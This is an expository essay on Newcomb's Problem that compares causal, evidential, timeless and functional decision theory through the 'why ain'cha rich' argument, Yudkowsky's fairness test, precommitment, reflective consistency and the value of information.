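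An agent who follows EDT also switches at some point as the predictor becomes more accurate, so the switch itself is not a special problem for FDT. Under TDT or FDT, the agent's choice depends on how much the output of her computation changes the probability of a full box, and that effect can grow gradually along the series. But while EDT's threshold concerns a correlation that she can estimate from the predictor's record, she can't estimate this effect the same way, because a predictor who relies on her age may be right just as often as one who follows her reasoning.

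Yudkowsky and Soares know of no method for inferring subjunctive dependence comparable to Pearl's method for inferring causes from observation and experiment. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. A randomised trial would not reveal subjunctive dependence, because if a coin toss determined how many boxes each player took, the players' choices would no longer come from their own reasoning. Even a predictor who had followed that reasoning perfectly would then be right only half the time.

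## Whether better results justify rejecting the dominant option

One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" With a 99% accurate predictor, people who take only the opaque box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000. Anyone can calculate these averages in advance, and two-boxers want money as much as one-boxers do.

Arif Ahmed turns the taunt into an argument for EDT in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In outline:

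1. Everyone agrees that one-boxers do better on average.
2. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
3. An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes, so she chooses the option that foreseeably does worse.
4. So CDT gives the wrong advice in Newcomb's Problem.

Yudkowsky argues for TDT in a similar way, since an agent who follows it also takes one box. Two-boxers accept the average results but deny that these results show which choice is rational.

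### Riches reserved for the irrational

Gibbard and Harper concluded instead that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and rewards the people he expects to act irrationally, then irrational people will get rich. Yudkowsky illustrates their view with a powerful being who pays people to believe that the sky is green, which would be a profitable belief but still a false one.

Lewis defended two-boxing in the same way in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He said that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He called the one-boxers "pre-rewarded", because the money was in place before they acted and their act didn't put it there. A two-boxer takes all the money in the room even if the opaque box is empty, while a one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind even if it is full. On this view, their winnings are a poor measure of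 how well they chose, because the one-boxer had much more money available.

Joyce makes the same point with a dialogue in his 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. A psychologist has put $1,000,000 in a person's bank account only if he predicted that she would refuse an offer of $1,000. Irene, who refused the offer and is now rich, asks Rachel, who took the $1,000, why she isn't rich too. Rachel answers that the psychologist knew she was the type who takes the money, so $1,000 was the most she was ever going to get, and it was reasonable to take it.

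Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type who refuses the $1,000. Rachel admits that she does, and Irene takes this as proof that refusing was the better choice. But Joyce thinks Rachel has conceded nothing. Rachel envies Irene's options, because a refuser chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, but she still thinks Irene was wrong to take the smaller amount.

Lewis doubted that this reply should persuade a one-boxer. He concluded that the two sides couldn't even agree that a predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be, because a one-boxer who follows EDT can consistently deny it.

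To show this, he imagined that the predictor changes his policy and announces that he will fill the opaque box only if he expects the agent to choose irrationally by the standard of EDT. Let a be the agent's probability that the box is full if she takes one box, and b her probability that it is full if she takes both. One-boxing is rational under EDT if a − b is greater than 0.001, and two-boxing is rational if it is less. There are three possibilities:

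- Suppose a − b is less than 0.001. Then one-boxing is irrational, so the predictor fills the box for one-boxers. But this makes a close to 1 and b close to 0, so a − b is far more than 0.001.
- Suppose a − b is greater than 0.001. Then two-boxing is irrational, so the predictor fills the box for two-boxers. But this makes a close to 0 and b close to 1, so a − b is negative.
- Suppose a − b is exactly 0.001. Then neither choice is irrational, so the predictor never fills the box. But this makes both probabilities practically zero, and so is the difference between them.

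Each possibility leads to a contradiction, so the predictor can't carry out this policy if the agent believes his announcement. Under EDT, a choice is rational if the agent expects a large enough reward for it, so an irrational choice can be rewarded that well only if the agent doesn't expect it. Under CDT, an irrational choice can be rewarded even when everyone expects the reward. Lewis called the dispute a standoff because two-boxers can consistently deny that their poor results count against two-boxing, and one-boxers can consistently say that they do.

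Someone who follows TDT can't simply argue, as one-boxers do, that better results justify rejecting the dominant option. In the gum case, she has to accept that abstainers tend to outlive chewers, even though abstaining is the wrong choice according to TDT. To use results against CDT, she needs a way to tell which differences in results count against a theory.

### Comparing people with the same evidence

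Ahmed compares people who have the same information. He needs a restriction like this because Gibbard and Harper thought their version with visible money reduced the argument to absurdity. Nearly everyone who gets the million in that version leaves the extra $1,000, and Ahmed agrees with Gibbard and Harper that this is irrational. An agent who can see the million belongs to a narrower group, where those who take both boxes end up $1,000 richer. In the original problem, nobody has information that would put her in a narrower group, so he thinks the average results still apply.

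A defender of FDT cannot give this reply, because they think the agent should leave the $1,000 even when she can see the million.

Evidential agents can also end up poor. In a case that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius described in 2008, Mary bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of them. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win or lose it.

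| | Red Sox win | Yankees win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Red Sox | +2 | −1 |
| Bet on the Yankees | −2 | +1 |

If Mary hears that she will win her bet, she would gain 2 by betting on the Red Sox and 1 by betting on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, she would lose 1 on the Red Sox and 2 on the Yankees. Under EDT, she therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of 0.7 per game. Arntzenius holds that a causal agent would ignore the announcements, bet on the Yankees every time and gain an average of 0.7 per game. The causal agent could then use her better results as an argument against EDT.

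Ahmed answers that once Mary has heard the announcement, she should no longer base her choice on the long-run record. He compares her to someone who has had dizzy spells all weekend and is deciding whether to see a doctor. People who go for a check-up are ill more often than people who don't, but this person should still go.

That may be a good answer, but it weakens Ahmed's case against two-boxers, who also say that average results across a population don't settle what one person should do in her own circumstances. Unlike Ahmed, they count the contents of the opaque box among those circumstances, even though the agent can't see them.

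### Yudkowsky's test for a fair problem

Yudkowsky looks instead at a problem's mechanism, meaning the procedure that fixes each agent's outcome. He distinguishes two classes of problem:

- In an **action-determined** problem, nothing about the agent affects the outcome except acts she has already performed.
- In a **decision-determined** problem, the choice she would make can affect the outcome too, even before she makes it, provided that she does face that choice at some point. Nothing else about her matters, including her genes, her name and the way she reasons.

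Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, but not the other way round.

| Problem | What about the agent affects the outcome | Action-determined? | Decision-determined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predictor fills the box after watching her choose | Her act | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's Problem, with a predictor who extrapolates her decision | Her act, and what she was going to choose | No | Yes |
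| Chewing gum | Her act and her genes | No | No |
| A predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who follows TDT | Her act and the theory she follows | No | No |

Yudkowsky considers decision-determined problems fair, so he holds that an agent's poor results in one reflect on how it decides. The gum case isn't fair in this sense. Abstainers live longer mostly because few of them have the gene CGTA, and a carrier who also abstained would raise her risk of death from 89% to 99%. Their longer lives therefore give her no reason to want their way of deciding, though she may wish she had their genes.

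The predictor in the last row of the table is unfair to followers of TDT, who find the opaque box empty whatever they choose. They may as well take the $1,000, and so may everyone else, since no choice affects the box's contents. In Newcomb's Problem, by contrast, anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, even if she chose it because it came first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor "punishes two-boxers" rather than rational agents.

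They also think Gibbard and Harper beg the question by replying that the predictor rewards irrationality, because whether one-boxing is irrational is what is in dispute. It is reasonable to say this of a predictor who rewards people for choosing in alphabetical order, since choosing that way gives terrible results in almost every other situation.

A record of outcomes can't show that a problem is fair, because the agent also has to know how the problem works. In Yudkowsky's example, everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. But everyone who took B happened to have a gene that makes it a bad choice, and people without the gene would be ill for only a day after taking it. Someone who knows all this and lacks the gene should take B, even though the recorded outcomes match the choices perfectly and favour A.

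Nozick's original version of Newcomb's Problem fails Yudkowsky's test because, according to a footnote, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if he expects someone to decide by tossing a coin. A person who takes only the opaque box because of a coin toss therefore does worse than one who does so after thinking, so the payoff depends on how people decide as well as what they choose. Yudkowsky drops this condition and assumes that the predictor treats both people alike.

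Yudkowsky applies these definitions to Rachel. To be rich, she only needed to be someone who refuses the $1,000. She didn't need Irene's genes, intelligence or theory of choice, so he thinks her envy is quite unlike a gene carrier's. Joyce's Rachel treats her type as a fact settled before she chose, while Yudkowsky thinks she settles it by deciding as she does.

### Whether the test is neutral

A causal theorist can accept Yudkowsky's two classes of problem and say that only action-determined problems are fair. Newcomb's Problem would then be unfair, because part of the outcome depends on a forecast made before the agent acted. Yudkowsky agrees that it sounds just to hold people responsible only for what they have done, and that nobody outperforms a causal agent in action-determined problems.

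Yudkowsky's imaginary agent Gloria does best in the wider class of decision-determined problems, but this follows from how he defines her and the problems. Only the agent's decision matters in these problems, and Gloria always picks the decision with the best expected outcome, so no agent could do better. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he has not yet shown her to be rational.

Yudkowsky and Soares define fair problems slightly differently, as problems whose outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that this could mean several things. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's Problem isn't fair, because its outcome also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz accepts that FDT does best in many fair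 problems on one reading of the definition, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares found a difficulty with the definition of a fair problem. Suppose a machine runs a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who presses the same button as the copy. Fiona always loses, while an agent who follows CDT might win. The machine responds only to which button each player presses, so the game seems to meet the definition, but it is plainly unfair to Fiona. They suggest the right comparison is with a game in which the causal agent must act differently from *his* copy. But they know of no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another.

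Some critics ignore the restriction to fair problems. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT, so that adopting the theory would make people worse off. A reader on LessWrong replied that one can invent such a world for any theory, and that FDT's supporters claim only that it does best in fair problems. The reply is right about this example, but FDT's supporters still need a definition of fairness that a causal theorist could accept.

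### Committing in advance

A causal agent would be willing to commit in advance to one-boxing, but not to avoiding gum. This was Yudkowsky's first evidence that the two problems differ in structure. He also uses it to suggest that CDT is inconsistent over time, since its followers would have to restrict their own later choices to get the result they want.

Someone who needs to restrict her own future choices usually expects her preferences to change. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them. A causal theorist can reply that in Newcomb's Problem the agent's preferences stay the same, and she commits early only to influence the predictor.

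Yudkowsky presents this reply fairly, using a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen. Row first decides whether to trust Column, who then decides whether to honour or exploit that trust. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Column honours | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row is cautious | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by exploiting Row, whatever she has done. Row foresees this and is cautious, so each gets 2. If Column could visibly bind himself to honour her trust, Row would trust him and he would get 3. Even if committing reduced his payoff by 0.2, he would still get 2.8, which is more than 2. His preferences never change, and he accepts the reduction only to influence Row. The causal theorist thinks early commitment works the same way in Newcomb's Problem.

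Yudkowsky answers that the two cases differ. Row may not be able to read Column's mind, so if Column silently resolves to honour her trust, she may be cautious anyway and leave him with 1. But Newcomb's predictor foresees a last-minute decision just as well as an early resolution. People who commit early and people who decide on the spot both average $990,000 if they take one box. Yudkowsky thinks that if the timing doesn't affect the outcome, it shouldn't affect which choice the agent favours.

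The causal theorist will say that an early commitment brings about the million, while someone who decides late merely finds it there. Yudkowsky compares this with an excuse an evidential agent could give in Newcomb's Soda. Before drinking, she would rather commit to vanilla ice cream, because this gains her an extra $1,000 and is no evidence about which soda she will get. Once she has drunk the soda and can choose freely, she eats chocolate, at least without the tickle defence. She could say the two decisions differ because only the late one is evidence about which soda she drank. Yudkowsky thinks anyone who rejects this excuse should also reject the causal theorist's.

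But a causal theorist has a reason to treat the two excuses differently, because she thinks a choice should be judged by its effects and not by what it reveals about the world. The comparison will persuade only someone who already thinks that decisions with the same outcome are equally good, however that outcome came about. Yudkowsky admits that this argument is a thinly disguised version of the original disagreement.

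### Rewriting the decision rule

He therefore tries the more general test of reflective consistency, which a theory fails if its followers would wish for a different one.

Suppose an agent can edit her own decision rule, as a computer program might, and expects a predictor to examine her tomorrow. Even under CDT, she should add an exception that makes her take one box in Newcomb's Problem, because the edit comes before the prediction and influences it. CDT gives her no such reason to add an exception for the chewing gum problem.

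She could avoid the charge by valuing CDT so highly for its own sake that no sum of money would make her give it up. Yudkowsky considers that kind of consistency trivial. Anyone tempted by it can imagine that the opaque box may contain a cure for her daughter's cancer instead of money.

A decision theory that fails the test is not always at fault. Yudkowsky imagines a being who offers a mother $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B, and will kill her daughter unless she chooses by alphabetical order. The being can read her mind, so choosing box A in order to save her daughter isn't enough. If she could, she should rewrite her rule to follow the alphabet in this one situation. This is no objection to caring about consequences, because the being rewards her way of thinking rather than her choice. The test therefore counts against CDT only if Newcomb's Problem is fair, which the two sides already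 dispute.

The causal theorist can also accept everything Yudkowsky says about the edit. Making the edit is rational because of its effects, though it leads to an irrational act later. A case from Yudkowsky and Soares shows that a disposition can be useful even when acting on it is not sensible. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a damaging secret unless the agent pays $1,000. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000. The blackmailer runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but she wrongly predicts this of 0.09% of the people who would refuse.

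| | Average cost of the disposition | Cost once the program is running |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | $900 | $1,000,000 |

A causal agent would commit in advance to refusing, because refusers lose $100 less on average. If she had not committed and the program were already running, she would pay. An FDT agent would refuse even then. The causal theorist sees no inconsistency in her position, because the commitment could have prevented the threat, but refusing now can't.

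A causal agent also would not edit herself into a follower of TDT. Yudkowsky goes too far in saying that one who foresaw such problems would turn herself wholly into Gloria. Suppose one predictor examined her last week and another will examine her tomorrow. An edit today can influence only tomorrow's prediction. She would do best with a rule that takes one box from the new predictor and both boxes from the old one, which is worth $1,000 more to her than one-boxing with both. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a recent defence of FDT's advice, grants this in a footnote but says it hardly matters for people, since nobody has yet modelled them in enough detail.

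### Paying not to know

Yudkowsky's last argument is about information. Suppose the predictor's forecasts are almost never wrong, and he usually fills the opaque box before the agent chooses, but in 10% of cases he fills it after seeing the choice.

A causal agent who doesn't know the order takes one box. She has a 10% chance of causing the million to appear, which is worth $100,000 to her, and she gives up only $1,000. The predictor foresees this, so she receives $1,000,000 whichever order he follows.

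Suppose that before any prediction, a friend offers to tell her who moves first. If she hears that the predictor moves first, she will take both boxes, and he will foresee that and leave her with $1,000. If she hears that he moves second, she will take one box and get $1,000,000. Her expected payoff with the information is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900, so she would pay up to $899,100 not to be told. Yudkowsky considers this a terrible sign in a theory of choice. Gloria would take one box whatever she heard, so the information could never hurt her.

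A causal theorist can answer that the agent avoids the information only because of its effect on the predictor. Similarly, a spy can reasonably prefer not to know her colleagues' names because her captors could force her to reveal them. The timing of the offer supports this answer. Suppose the friend makes the offer only after any advance prediction. The information can no longer change what the predictor has done, and there is a 90% chance that it will let the agent safely take another $1,000. The agent would now pay up to $900 to *hear* it. Nielsen's result that only CDT respects the value of information needn't conflict with Yudkowsky's example, because results of this kind normally assume that learning something doesn't alter the state.

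An evidential agent has more trouble here, because she would pay to avoid information. Suppose she faces the ordinary Newcomb's Problem without the tickle defence, and someone offers to show her what is in the opaque box. She knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. If the predictor is 99% accurate about people who look, she expects $11,000 from looking and $990,000 from not looking, so she would pay up to $979,000 not to look. She can't use the causal agent's excuse, because the box is already full or empty and looking would not change that. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, FDT agents never pay to avoid information. Fiona would take one box even after looking, so she has no reason to avoid it.

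### Judging acts or judging dispositions

These replies all depend on separating how good an act is from how good it is to be someone who would perform it. This distinction is central to MacAskill's objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). A theory can assess acts, dispositions, rules or characters, and he finds it unclear which of these Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they say that FDT gets the most utility.

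He also distinguishes the standard for a good result from the method for reaching it. A chess player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she may play better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing out her queen too early. A person might likewise get better results by not reasoning as CDT prescribes, even if CDT correctly describes which acts are rational.

MacAskill thinks FDT does very badly if acts are judged by their results. His principle of Guaranteed Payoffs says that an agent who is certain what each option would bring her should choose the best one. An FDT agent violates it when she takes a visible million but leaves the visible $1,000 beside it, and when she takes the box with the bomb. FDT's defenders reply that FDT agents hardly ever face a bomb, which is a reason to favour the disposition, while MacAskill's principle is about the act.

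Schwarz accepts that it can make sense to consider how an agent's disposition affects the situations she gets into. An engineer would have to do this to build an agent that does well over its whole lifetime. But the best design would depend on the environment, and the engineer could also change what the agent wants. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build an agent who follows causal decision theory and cares about other people. If the agent also had enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in, she would refuse blackmail too.

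Reputation can also help causal agents. Yudkowsky notes that a causal agent may leave the $1,000 if this will lead the predictor to fill the box in the next round. This fails if everyone knows there will be exactly five rounds. She will take both boxes in the fifth, so she gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 in the fourth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Reputation also doesn't help someone facing a stranger who can read her intentions in her face. Yudkowsky stresses that people can read each other slightly, and that by his standard even a tiny influence of disposition on prediction makes CDT's calculations wrong. But a tiny influence often won't change the choice. If a person's disposition changed the chance of a full box by only 0.0001, one-boxing would gain her $100 on average and cost her $1,000.

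In an exchange below his post, Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He preferred to test theories on a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, and he thought causal agents usually do better on that test. He added that he couldn't prove his test was the right one.

Anyone who defends TDT by its results has to assume that an act can be rational because the disposition behind it leads to better results, even when the agent can no longer affect the state. They also have to treat the prediction as part of what the agent decides, and the gene as part of her circumstances. Causal theorists assume that a rational act is the best one available in the agent's actual circumstances, which they take to include the prediction.

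That assumption has an unwelcome consequence, which Yudkowsky tries to make vivid with a higher-stakes version of Newcomb's problem. A black hole is heading for Earth. The transparent box holds a device with a 5% chance of deflecting it, and the opaque box holds either nothing or a device with a 99% chance. If the predictor is 99% accurate and the devices work independently, Earth survives about 98% of the time when the chooser is a one-boxer, and about 6% of the time when she is a two-boxer. The causal theorist has to say that the two-boxer chooses rationally, even though it would have been better if someone had made her commit to one-boxing beforehand.

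*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. It treats FDT as a theory of which commitments are worth making, and CDT or EDT as the theory of which acts are rational. A person would make one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. She would then pay Parfit's driver out of loyalty to her past self, even if she thought paying was irrational. The essay's author prefers a more orthodox view of FDT but thinks this one makes the same advice easier to accept.

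The proposal works for someone who can bind herself. If she can still reconsider when she sees the bomb, she faces the original question again, because under CDT she should break the commitment and pay the $100. The essay leaves open the empirical question of whether anyone could keep such a commitment when her life was at stake.
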